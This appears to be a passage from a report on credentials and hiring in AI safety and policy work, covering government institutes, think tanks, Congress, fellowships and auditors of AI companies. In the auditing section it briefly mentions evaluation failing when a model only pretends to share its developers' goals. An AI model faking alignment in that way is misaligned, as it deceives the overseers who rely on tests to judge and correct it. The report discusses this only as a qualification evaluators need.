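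OPM has since told agencies to stop using self-ratings to rank applicants, and to include at least one technical or alternative assessment in each competition. These changes probably matter more than the rule on degrees. An agency that drops a degree requirement without having a good test has less reliable information than before, and may favor applicants from famous employers and universities. With a good test, it can identify able people who don't have a degree, even when most applicants do.

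The 2210 reform's changes to degree rules will probably have little effect on their own, since people could already qualify through experience. A fair evaluation would compare the share of new IT staff without degrees before and after April 2026, separately for agencies that introduced real skills tests and those that didn't. It would also need performance ratings for the people hired, because a rise in that share would show only that hiring had become more open, not that it had become better.

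### Pay, nationality and security clearance

Governments struggle to hire AI specialists for several reasons, some unrelated to degree rules. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* examined the AI Office in autumn 2025, when it had more than 125 staff but no head for its safety unit. The people interviewed gave explanations that didn't concern degrees: low pay, a hiring process that took several months, and the limited supply of European specialists.

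Recent AI Office job adverts listed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn over a million dollars. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited for an answer. The office could hire only EU citizens, and political pressure to balance nationalities slowed hiring further.

AISI uses an allowance to pay more than the civil service normally does. At the lowest level in its research scientist advert, the base salary is £42,495, and a "technical talent allowance" of at least £42,505 doubles it. At the highest level, the total reaches £135,000. AISI is a poor test of what happens when a government drops degree rules, because it also changed pay and hiring procedures. According to Transformer, AISI also began with more than twice the AI Office's budget and had no law to enforce.

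Nationality rules can exclude researchers however strong their publications are. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* requires US citizenship, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American universities and companies. AISI's general policy is to sponsor visas for technical staff, but its research scientist advert offered no sponsorship and applied the civil service's nationality rules, so a foreign researcher could be ineligible for that campaign.

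Security clearance can block people an agency has already chosen. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a backlog at the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Degree requirements can't explain a delay at this stage. In Britain, AISI warns that ordinary levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level ten or more.

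Better rules on qualifications do not help applicants when a body has no vacancies. At the end of September 2026, none of the American centre's six teams was hiring. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that staff have left and that the centre has no permanent leader.

A rough calculation shows how these barriers combine. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world could do a certain job at the AI Office, and that 95% of them have a suitable degree, 20% are EU citizens and 30% would accept the pay. If these traits are unrelated, 57 people are both eligible and willing. The effect of changing one rule at a time would be:

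| Change | People eligible and willing |
|---|---|
| No change | 57 |
| Drop the degree rule | 60 |
| Raise pay so that 60% would accept | 114 |
| Drop the citizenship rule | 285 |

The percentages are invented, but the ranking will hold whenever nearly all qualified people have degrees and few have the right passport. It would change for jobs such as software engineering or operations, where more good candidates lack degrees. The calculation also counts the 57 and the extra three as equally good. A rule that excludes only 5% of the office's candidates could still exclude the best engineer of the 60.

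## Credentials in think tanks and legislative offices

No law requires think tanks or members of Congress to hire graduates, and neither has anything like the federal grades or the European Commission's diploma rules. Many think tanks still want a graduate degree for senior posts, partly because their staff have to convince people who know very little about them.

### Credibility with outsiders

A congressional aide who gets a memo about exports of AI chips probably can't check the technical claims, and may have only ten minutes to read it. A journalist looking for an expert to quote has a similar problem. Both can see whether the writer or expert has a doctorate or used to work at the Commerce Department. In its guide to policy master's degrees, 80,000 Hours says that a graduate degree makes people more likely to hire someone and to listen to them. This is practitioners' advice, but it fits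 the reviewing experiment by Huber and colleagues, in which even specialists reviewed a paper more favorably when it carried a famous name.

In the studies of employer learning, education mattered less to pay as employers saw more of someone's work. Outside audiences have less chance to learn how good an analyst is, because officials change jobs and their replacements don't know the analyst. Even a think tank that knows exactly how good its analysts are may therefore have a reason to prefer one with a formal credential.

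Suppose it has to choose between two people. Anna has no doctorate, and 60% of her recommendations are sound. Ben has a doctorate, and 50% of his are sound. Officials can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, so they go by the title and act on 20% of Anna's and 30% of Ben's. If each makes 100 recommendations, the results are:

| Analyst | Acted on | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20 | 12 | 8 |
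| Ben | 30 | 15 | 15 |

A think tank will hire Ben if it counts only its successes. If it thinks bad advice does as much harm as good advice does good, it should hire Anna and ask a well-known colleague to co-sign her memos.

How much a title helps also depends on the audience. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, another 80,000 Hours guide, 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff had Ivy League degrees under President Biden, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term.

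Policy analysts can't easily point to results instead of credentials. 80,000 Hours warns in *AI policy and strategy research* that research takes a long time to have any effect. Even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a particular study made a difference, or whether the policy was a good one. Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, thought most think tanks would usually fail if judged by whether governments adopted their ideas.

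Much of the work is also never published under the analyst's name. A staffer's best work may be a confidential briefing, a clause in a bill or a letter that a senator signed. The next employer can't read the briefing and may have only the candidate's word for who wrote the clause, but it can easily check a degree.

### Research and advocacy think tanks

The usually cited figures on doctorates in think tanks come from *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy, 2012), which compares think tanks founded in different periods using public information about their scholars' education. In the groups Troy compared, 53% of scholars at think tanks founded before 1960 had PhDs, compared with 23% at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13% at those founded later.

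Troy thinks the difference reflects a change in what think tanks are for. The early ones resembled universities without students, and some deliberately stayed out of political fights. In 1971, the American Enterprise Institute sent Congress a study of a proposed supersonic aircraft a few days after the Senate narrowly voted against funding it. When a Senate aide asked why the study hadn't arrived sooner, the institute's president replied that he hadn't wanted to affect the vote. The aide and a colleague were so shocked that they helped found the Heritage Foundation, which set out to promote conservative policies.

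Later think tanks put even more emphasis on communication. The Center for American Progress, founded in 2003, spent about 40% of its resources on communication and outreach in 2008 and had 11 full-time bloggers. An organisation like this needs people who can write quickly and do well on television, and a doctorate is poor evidence of either ability. A doctorate may also add less credibility there, since officials can often guess what the organisation will conclude.

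Troy's figures are about 15 years old, though 80,000 Hours still cites them from Daniel Drezner's 2017 book *The Ideas Industry*. Troy doesn't list the think tanks he counted. He also compared different organisations at one point in time, so his figures can't show that any particular think tank now hires fewer PhDs than it used to.

A think tank's age is also only a rough guide to its work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is young, but it has done the patient research that Troy associates with old think tanks. It was studying controls on AI exports in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, and its researchers later testified to Congress on the subject. Candidates can learn more from a think tank's staff biographies than from its age.

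80,000 Hours reports that many think tanks take people with a bachelor's degree for internships and junior posts, but usually want at least a master's for senior ones. PhDs are common among senior researchers, though employers often accept a master's plus several years in policy or government as roughly equivalent.

### Congress

Congressional offices ask for fewer formal credentials. The R Street Institute's *Working On The Hill*, which uses figures from about 2019, reports that a bachelor's was the highest degree for nearly 60% of staff in House members' personal offices, compared with a little over a third of committee staff.

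In the House's own survey, *2019 Compensation and Diversity Study Report* (2019), 53.3% of respondents reported a bachelor's as their highest degree and 19.8% a master's. Only about half of the staff replied, but in *Congressional diversity and pay*, the R Street Institute got similar results from separate records of everyone who worked in the House in March 2019. It also found that many of them were lawyers.

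The need for outside credibility may explain part of the difference between Congress and think tanks. Staff in a personal office work for one member of Congress, who sees their work every day. They speak to outsiders in the name of that member, whose authority comes from voters, so an aide's degree adds little. The work is also broad. An aide may cover several unrelated subjects in a day, and a new aide may spend much of the day answering the phone.

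Low pay probably matters too. In the R Street figures, the median annual salary of a House legislative assistant is $36,000. Tuition for a master's in security studies at Georgetown University, at 2023–24 prices, is almost two and a half times that. An office that required such a degree would lose many applicants who had other options.

Members of Congress can also set their own hiring criteria. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, scored offices on their employees' education and found newly elected members near both the top and the bottom. Some of those near the bottom had put more weight on military service and other experience.

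Committees do more of the detailed legislative work. Their staff help amend bills and decide which ones go forward, and they tend to specialise, so legal training or deep subject knowledge is more useful. Committee jobs also pay better, averaging $102,400 in the official survey, compared with $69,379 across the House. Age may explain some of the gap in education, since members' offices have the youngest staff, some of whom will go to graduate school later.

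These jobs have few formal requirements, but competition for them can be fierce. Strong performers can still rise quickly. *The US AI policy landscape* suggests that an intern might reach an influential policy post in two or three years, about as long as it takes to complete a master's or a law degree.

### Three graduate degrees

People who go to graduate school for a policy career usually choose between a policy master's, a law degree and a PhD. The table uses Mincer's formula, with a discount rate of 10%, to estimate how much each degree would have to raise pay to make up for the years without income. It leaves out tuition.

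| Degree | Time in the US | Direct cost | Pay rise needed | What it mainly opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy master's | Usually two years | Tuition from nothing to about $131,000 | 22% | General policy posts in agencies and think tanks |
| Law degree | Three years | Generally more than a policy master's | 35% | Government legal work and legal advocacy, with well-paid work outside policy as a fallback |
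| PhD | Five or six years | Usually funded, with a stipend or paid teaching | 65–82% | Academic posts, and senior posts in science policy and research funding |

The 22% target is demanding. In 2014, federal employees with a graduate degree had a median salary 19% higher than those with only a bachelor's, and some of that gap must come from age and ability. However, many students don't give up two years' pay, because Washington's policy schools hold evening classes and keep workloads light enough for students to hold a job.

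Costs also vary widely between schools. Anschell reports in *Policy school can be a really good deal* that Princeton charges its policy students no tuition and pays them $35,000 a year. Two years' tuition at Harvard came to $115,320 in 2023–24, and a dean there told him that only about eight of the 500 people admitted each year got full funding.

80,000 Hours usually recommends a policy master's degree and thinks a PhD is seldom worth the time for someone committed to American policy work. The exceptions include people who have already started a PhD, who can do one faster in Britain, or who want an agency job where it is an advantage. A law degree makes most sense for someone who wants to do legal work or keep that option open.

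### The degree and what comes with it

A policy master's gives students a credential, contacts and knowledge of how government works. These benefits are hard to separate, and the credential may be the least informative of them. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading policy schools admit between 15% and 50% of applicants, and that some others admit about 80%. If a school admits half of its applicants using a score that correlates 0.33 with later performance, those admitted will perform on average only about 0.26 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with 0.75 for a programme that admits 3% using the same score.

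Finishing the degree may do little more to distinguish strong students from weak ones. Students at the two schools Anschell was considering told him that grades don't matter and that it is nearly impossible to fail, even without going to class. This is hearsay, since he hadn't started the course when he wrote.

The subject of a degree doesn't seem to matter much. One reviewer of the 80,000 Hours guide knew several people with international relations degrees who worked entirely on domestic policy at the White House. The reviewer thought employers treated the degree as a sign of intelligence and a general understanding of government.

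Contacts are probably the more valuable part of a policy degree, because organisations fill many policy jobs through people they know, without advertising them. At Washington's policy schools, most teachers also have policy jobs, many students work in policy during the day, and former students work in institutions across the city. Some employers also take only graduate students as interns, so enrolling can lead to work experience before a student has completed any courses.

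Students also pick up practical knowledge, such as how Congress approves spending or which agency controls exports. They could learn much of this from books, but an outsider often doesn't know what to look up, and books seldom explain which officials trust each other.

Someone who spends the same two years working in Congress earns a salary and gains similar contacts and knowledge but no degree, while someone who does an academic master's in a distant city may get the degree but few of the contacts. Comparing how the two groups fare when they apply to think tanks would give a rough idea of what the credential itself is worth, though the people who choose each route may differ in other ways.

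### Whether a graduate degree is necessary

80,000 Hours calls a graduate credential "useful and often necessary" for policy jobs, particularly senior ones. People often move between Congress, agencies and think tanks, so someone who doesn't need a graduate degree in a congressional office may need one for their next job. Anschell found the same in his own field, foreign-aid policy, where many employers consider only people with a master's degree for senior roles.

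Others put more weight on experience. Several AI safety leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey would accept one to three years of experience plus a short course on AI. However, they were discussing how much applicants needed to know about AI, and may still have wanted a degree. 80,000 Hours also recommends that most new graduates work for one to three years, but as preparation for graduate school.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a degree is rarely necessary for a first job in a member's office but often expected of a senior fellow at an old think tank. There is little evidence on whether ten years of good work would make up for not having a degree. The master's guide draws on its contributors' own careers, some reading and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. The contributors and the people they spoke to know the field well, but most of them probably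 have graduate degrees, and they rarely see what happens to people who were put off applying. Troy's count and the House figures are firmer, but they show who holds the jobs, not whether the degree helped them do the work. Almost all of the evidence is from the United States.

### Memos, drafts and testimony

Policy candidates can also share samples of their work, most commonly a memo. In a page or two, a memo usually sets out a decision, compares a few options and recommends one. An assessor can check whether the agency it calls on has the legal power to act, whether the author admits the main cost, and whether a busy official could use it. Academic writing is poor preparation for this because it generally starts with the method and leaves any advice to the end.

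Other kinds of work are evidence of different skills:

- **Consultation responses.** When a government asks for comments on a proposed rule, anyone can send one. An assessor can compare the response with the final rule and see whether officials dealt with its points, though they may have heard the same points from others.
- **Legislative drafting.** The author has to know which existing law to amend and how to define an AI model so that the bill covers the intended companies. Drafts are usually unsigned, so the assessor may need to ask a former colleague who wrote what.
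- **Testimony.** Committees choose their witnesses, so an invitation is partly a credential. The transcript is more useful, because it shows how the witness answered questions from politicians who may have been hostile.

Written work counts as evidence only if somebody reads it. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, lets applicants list their papers but asks them not to send any, because its staff wouldn't have time to read them all. A paper then works much like a degree, as a line on the résumé. TechCongress does read a technology policy memo from each applicant, and it hides applicants' names in the first round.

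AI tools have made the memo easier to write. In *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, Khan accepts that they can help with brainstorming and editing. She says it is noticeable when applicants use them to write large parts of their essays, but she can't know how often she has missed it. Successful applicants also have two interviews, where it is harder to rely on AI.

Public writing carries a political risk that replicating a paper doesn't. An article attacking one party's AI bill may impress that party's opponents but make its author unwelcome in the congressional offices of the party it attacked.

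### Fellowships that supply experience

Placement fellowships give people a paid first job in policy. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints the latest call for applications from Horizon, which places specialists in AI and other new technologies. The rules for TechCongress come from its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, and the stipend figures come from America's Future (2026). Applications for both 2027 programmes have closed.

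| Level | Experience | Yearly pay | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Usually under three years' work, and no PhD | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
| Horizon fellow | Usually three or more years' relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
| Horizon senior fellow | Usually 12 or more years, including leadership | $190,000 or more | Agencies, Congress or think tanks |
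| TechCongress fellow | Two to six years since a bachelor's degree | $78,000 | Congress |
| TechCongress senior fellow | Eight or more years | $100,600 | Congress |

Horizon says it values "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials", and it accepts deep self-study as evidence of expertise. It selects people through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. Degrees still affect the level at which someone enters, but a PhD that took five or six years counts for about the same as three years of relevant work. TechCongress counts each year of graduate study as a year of experience. It doesn't require a technical degree and says that graduates of short coding courses can be well qualified, but its rules are written as if every applicant has a bachelor's degree.

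Neither programme requires policy experience. TechCongress starts with three weeks of training on subjects such as how bills pass and how to write a memo, then helps fellows find an office. There, they may write legislation and prepare hearings. Khan calls the result "a master's in Congress". The comparison is fair because fellows gain contacts, a recognisable name on their résumés and the knowledge of government that MATS Research found many technical candidates lacked. They also have colleagues who can vouch for work that nobody outside the office has seen.

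Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time policy or government roles. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or other non-profits, and a third return to industry, mostly in jobs closer to policy. As with MATS, some of these people would probably have got policy jobs without the fellowship. Nearly every fellow finds a host, but this is weak evidence that offices rate them highly, because the programme pays the fellows and offices get an extra adviser for free.

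TechCongress takes only US citizens and certain people who came to the country as children without legal status. It rejects new graduates who have only a bachelor's, and internships don't count towards the two years. Horizon also runs a part-time online programme, and the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) lists no minimum education or experience for it. The programme isn't a full-time placement, so a new graduate who wants to work in Congress may still have to start by answering phones in a member's office.

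## How easily preparation must be understood in each sector

A congressional office may hire an aide after a few conversations, while a federal agency may want a university transcript before it considers the same person. Their requirements differ partly because different people have to understand the evidence. Four questions cover most of the variation between sectors:

1. How much does the first reader know about the work?
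2. How long does that reader spend on each application?
3. Does the employer have to justify its choice to anyone else?
4. Do people outside the organisation have to trust the person it hires?

Whether good work gets noticed depends on what the first reader knows and how much time they have. An expert with only a minute will look at names and titles, as a recruiter would. In a set of 25 interviews about careers in AI safety, one organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Spending five minutes on each would take 56 hours. One interviewee described CV screening that took 30 seconds per applicant. At that rate, the 670 applications would take under six hours, but the reader would have no time to open a link to someone's code.

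Employers who fully understand a candidate's work still need to justify the hire and earn the trust of outsiders. The head of a government research team may be certain that an engineer is excellent but still need evidence to show an official who can't read code. The candidate's evidence therefore has to convince everyone who can block the appointment, including the least expert.

| Employer | First reader | Time on first reading | Justification to others | Need for outsiders' trust |
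|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Recruiter or researcher | Minutes, or longer if a code test comes first | Mostly to colleagues and funders | Low, since other experts can check the results |
| Government institute | Personnel or talent staff | Short; NIST reads two pages | Formal, and open to complaints | Moderate, since ministers rely on the findings |
| Think tank | Policy staff | Probably minutes | To managers and funders | High |
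| Congressional member's office | Office staff | Probably minutes | To the member | High, since aides speak for the member, though the member's authority helps |
| Operations team | Recruiter, or a colleague filling in | Seconds to minutes | To colleagues | Low |
| AI company choosing an auditor | Probably safety or compliance staff | Probably long | To the board, government and public | Very high |

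Several of these entries are inferences, because think tanks, congressional offices and AI companies choosing auditors publish little about how they screen people. Employers can also change how easy a candidate's preparation must be to understand. Epoch AI gives the people reviewing applications more evidence by hiding CVs until applicants have answered some questions. AISI made unusual appointments easier to defend by agreeing conditions with a regulator in advance.

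### Three applicants and four posts

In this invented example, three people each apply for the same four jobs. A self-taught engineer has no degree but has carefully replicated a published AI safety result. A PhD graduate in machine learning has good papers, none of them about safety. A policy graduate has a master's degree and has interned in Congress, but has never done technical work.

| Post | Self-taught engineer | PhD graduate | Policy graduate |
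|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Résumé screen. Add a plain summary and a referee who has read the code | Research interview. Add a small safety project | Code test. Needs new skills |
| Government institute, technical post | Eligibility check. Add a technical report, if the rules allow it | Perhaps nationality rules. Otherwise, add a project testing models | Technical screen. Should try the institute's policy posts |
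| Think tank | Résumé screen. Add a policy brief and a known co-author | Writing test. Add a practice memo | Technical questions in the interview. Add a memo that an engineer has checked |
| Operations | Résumé screen. Add a record of running something | Doubts about motivation. Add organising experience and a clear reason for applying | Work test. Add experience with budgets or events |

Employers usually reject the engineer before anyone has examined the replication. For the research team, two sentences at the top of the application might be enough: "I reproduced the main result in five separate runs. It disappears if the test questions are reworded." A recruiter can understand that something interesting happened and pass the application to a researcher. At AISI, the talent team would recognise a technical report as an example of the "equivalent outputs" its advert accepts. But explaining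 the work better won't help the engineer get an American government post that legally requires a computer science degree.

The PhD graduate passes most initial application reviews but runs into trouble later. The research team's interviewer asks which safety problem they would work on and what result would change their mind. Someone who has never considered these questions will struggle, however good their papers are. The think tank's reviewers like the doctorate, but the graduate then sends them a memo whose first page is about method. In both cases, a few weeks of relevant work would help more than another qualification.

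The policy graduate is a good candidate for the think tank and for a policy post at the government institute. The research team is right to reject them, because they can't yet write the code the job needs. Clearer evidence can't replace a missing skill, so a rejected applicant should first find out whether they lack the skill or clear evidence of it.

None of the three candidates has an obvious advantage in operations. The replication shows persistence, the doctorate an ability to manage a long project, and the internship some experience of office life, but a manager has to guess whether any of the candidates can organise a conference or notice a mistake in a contract.

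### Operations staff and career changers

People who have already done these jobs elsewhere should have an easier time. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* describes shortages of executives, research managers and other mid-career staff. It draws on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, and reports similar views from other leaders. Someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 could be very useful even with little direct experience of AI. Research managers need some familiarity with safety research, but project managers and executive coaches can do the job well without being great researchers.

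Many experienced applicants have felt less welcome. Of the 25 interviewees, 18 were professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, healthcare, government and technology, and seven were organisation leaders or talent practitioners. Nine candidates didn't know which signals employers wanted, and three organisations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. One person with ten years' experience in product development was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count. Another went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

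Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that were easier to answer for applicants familiar with the AI safety community. Applicants did better if they had attended certain events, joined recognised programmes or knew the vocabulary. An adviser to career changers describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and failed in the first round without understanding why. After going to an effective altruism conference, the applicant said, "Oh, I get it now." The adviser thinks such people often lack "context", meaning knowledge of the field's organisations, ideas and history. That may be right, but the account doesn't include Open Philanthropy's reasons for the rejection.

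Doing the job requires some knowledge of the field. A grantmaker, for example, has to know what other funders support and why a promising approach might fail. Knowing the phrase "takeoff speed", which refers to how quickly AI might go from human-level to far greater ability, is much weaker evidence of preparation, because a newcomer may have thought hard about the idea without knowing its name. A hiring manager at a small AI governance group similarly wanted people who took the risks seriously and had thought about them, but didn't much care whether they knew the community's language, events or leading figures. Employers could test for such thinking directly by giving applicants a short background document and asking them to choose between two projects.

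Work tests can also correct mistakes employers make when they read operations résumés. One organisation found that people with impressive operational backgrounds did surprisingly badly in its trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled at setting priorities and working independently. But a test only helps if it matches the job, and another employer built its test around different skills from those its advert had emphasised.

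The interviews can't show how often employers reject the better candidate. Most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article on the subject, which probably attracted people with complaints. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. But some of the complaints are credible, because the organisations themselves have difficulty with outside credentials.

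A better application can't help with a job that nobody advertises. The adviser guesses that 30–50% of paid jobs in the field are filled through referrals, volunteering or other informal routes. A commenter put the figure above 80% for senior posts and at about 20% for junior ones. Nobody has measured this properly, but if the senior figure is roughly right, an experienced outsider may gain more from a short contract with an organisation than from months of rewriting a résumé.

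One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government programme. It gave graduates in any subject a single national assessment of skills such as writing and analysis. Every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. A shared assessment would save AI safety applicants from proving the same skills to each employer. It would be harder to arrange than in the federal government because dozens of independent organisations would have to accept the same result.

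### Qualifications for auditing AI companies

Audit firms seem to offer experienced outsiders a more familiar route into the field, but nobody has settled who is qualified to audit a leading AI company. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September and are due to hire external auditors under it by the end of 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee everyone involved. It creates no new legal requirement, and Stan notes that the companies set no date for finishing an audit.

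The Accord doesn't require auditors to have a degree, licence or certificate. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She recommends minimum qualifications for assessors. The gap is real, even though her own firm sells AI audits and would presumably meet those minimums. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another working auditor, also calls for rules, partly so that careless auditors can't undercut careful ones.

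Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how someone might attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and records. Desai thinks an audit needs both, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

The American accountancy body AICPA now offers a combination of SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over data and systems, and AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Both assess a company or product, so neither is much evidence of an individual examiner's skill.

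Some AI companies and evaluators have published their own criteria for independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise in assessing advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Evaluators also shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for deep technical expertise. It would rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the AI company or accept payment that depends on their findings. A board member can check for shares and contracts fairly easily, but may not know how to recognise deep expertise.

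Evidence of expertise can count against an evaluator. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. For example, an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says it takes no funding from leading AI companies and that the board appointment came after the investigation ended. A research lead would see a job at Anthropic as good evidence of skill, while a suspicious official may see it as a conflict of interest. Both have a point, and a clearer résumé won't resolve their disagreement.

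Fame is easier for officials to recognise. Curi mentions that a former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, a celebrated programmer, for the job of checking AI systems. A company can also choose a well-known firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, the consultancy's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Many directors who have never heard of METR will know Accenture. They still need to find out who will run the tests and, by the Forum's criteria, what other business Accenture and Anthropic do together. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to access or how they should report their findings.

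An audit firm's reputation may make up for an applicant's lack of a credential. A self-taught engineer could run technical tests while a colleague with formal audit experience signs the report. The engineer should be ready to disclose any shares, previous employers and close relationships in the industry, because an undisclosed conflict could discredit good work.

### Making work legible in another sector

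Candidates can also present the same work in a form that readers in another sector already understand. Suppose the self-taught engineer has written a blog post about the replication, which showed that rewording the questions in a published safety test greatly changes the results.

To turn the post into a paper, the engineer would have to compare the finding with earlier research, test more models, repeat the experiments and answer reviewers' objections. Reviewers may find a mistake or suggest a better test, which could improve the work. A paper also gives recruiters something familiar to look for, although the large number of AI-assisted papers has made acceptance weaker evidence.

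For a policy brief, the engineer first has to find someone whose decision depends on the test, such as an official choosing which AI system an agency should buy. The brief could recommend asking suppliers for results on several versions of the questions, estimate the extra cost and explain which office has the power to require them. It should leave out most of the code but link to it so a specialist can check it. A policy analyst should check the recommendation, since an engineer can easily address a sensible proposal to an office with no power to adopt it.

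As a rough illustration, suppose the paper takes 150 hours of work, plus months of waiting for reviews, and the brief takes 30 hours. If each job application takes four hours and one in 20 leads to an interview, the engineer could instead use the 150 hours to make about 37 more applications and get about two more interviews. If the engineer plans to make 40 applications anyway, the paper has to raise the interview rate from 5% to nearly 10% to be worth the time, while the brief has to raise it to only about 6%.

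These figures leave out the value of the paper or brief to anyone other than an employer. They also depend on there being enough suitable jobs to apply for, which may not be true in such a small field. Still, they are a good reason to start with the version that takes less work, especially for someone applying to several sectors.

Career changers can often rewrite their experience in terms outsiders understand in an afternoon. A hospital manager might replace "led service transformation" with "moved 60 staff to a new rota in four months without closing a ward". An AI safety organisation can understand that without knowing how hospitals work. The claim is much stronger if the applicant's former manager is willing to confirm it.

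### Choosing work for how it looks

Candidates who know what recruiters notice may choose projects to attract their attention. Checking whether a widely used research tool gives correct answers could take three months and only confirm that it does. A striking demonstration of a chatbot misbehaving might take a week and attract far more attention. If employers reward such demonstrations, capable people will do less checking, even when other researchers need it more.

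The signal also weakens as more people learn to produce it, as happened with tailored proposals on Freelancer.com. Recruiters in the 25 interviews described résumés that matched the advert too closely to be believable. Some of the applicants who sent them couldn't discuss their supposed experience when a recruiter called. An honest applicant who edits every line to match the advert now risks looking dishonest.

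However, making work understandable does more than promote the candidate, because officials who can't understand a finding about a safety test will probably keep relying on the test. To limit how much presentation shapes the research, a candidate can choose the question for its importance and set aside a fixed amount of time for presentation afterwards. The 30-hour brief would take a tenth of a 300-hour project.

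Employers can take on some of this work too, by stating in adverts which kinds of evidence they accept and by asking a specialist to review applications that a recruiter finds promising but can't judge. Reviewing a tenth of the 670 applications for the special-projects post would take a specialist about 11 hours, at ten minutes each.
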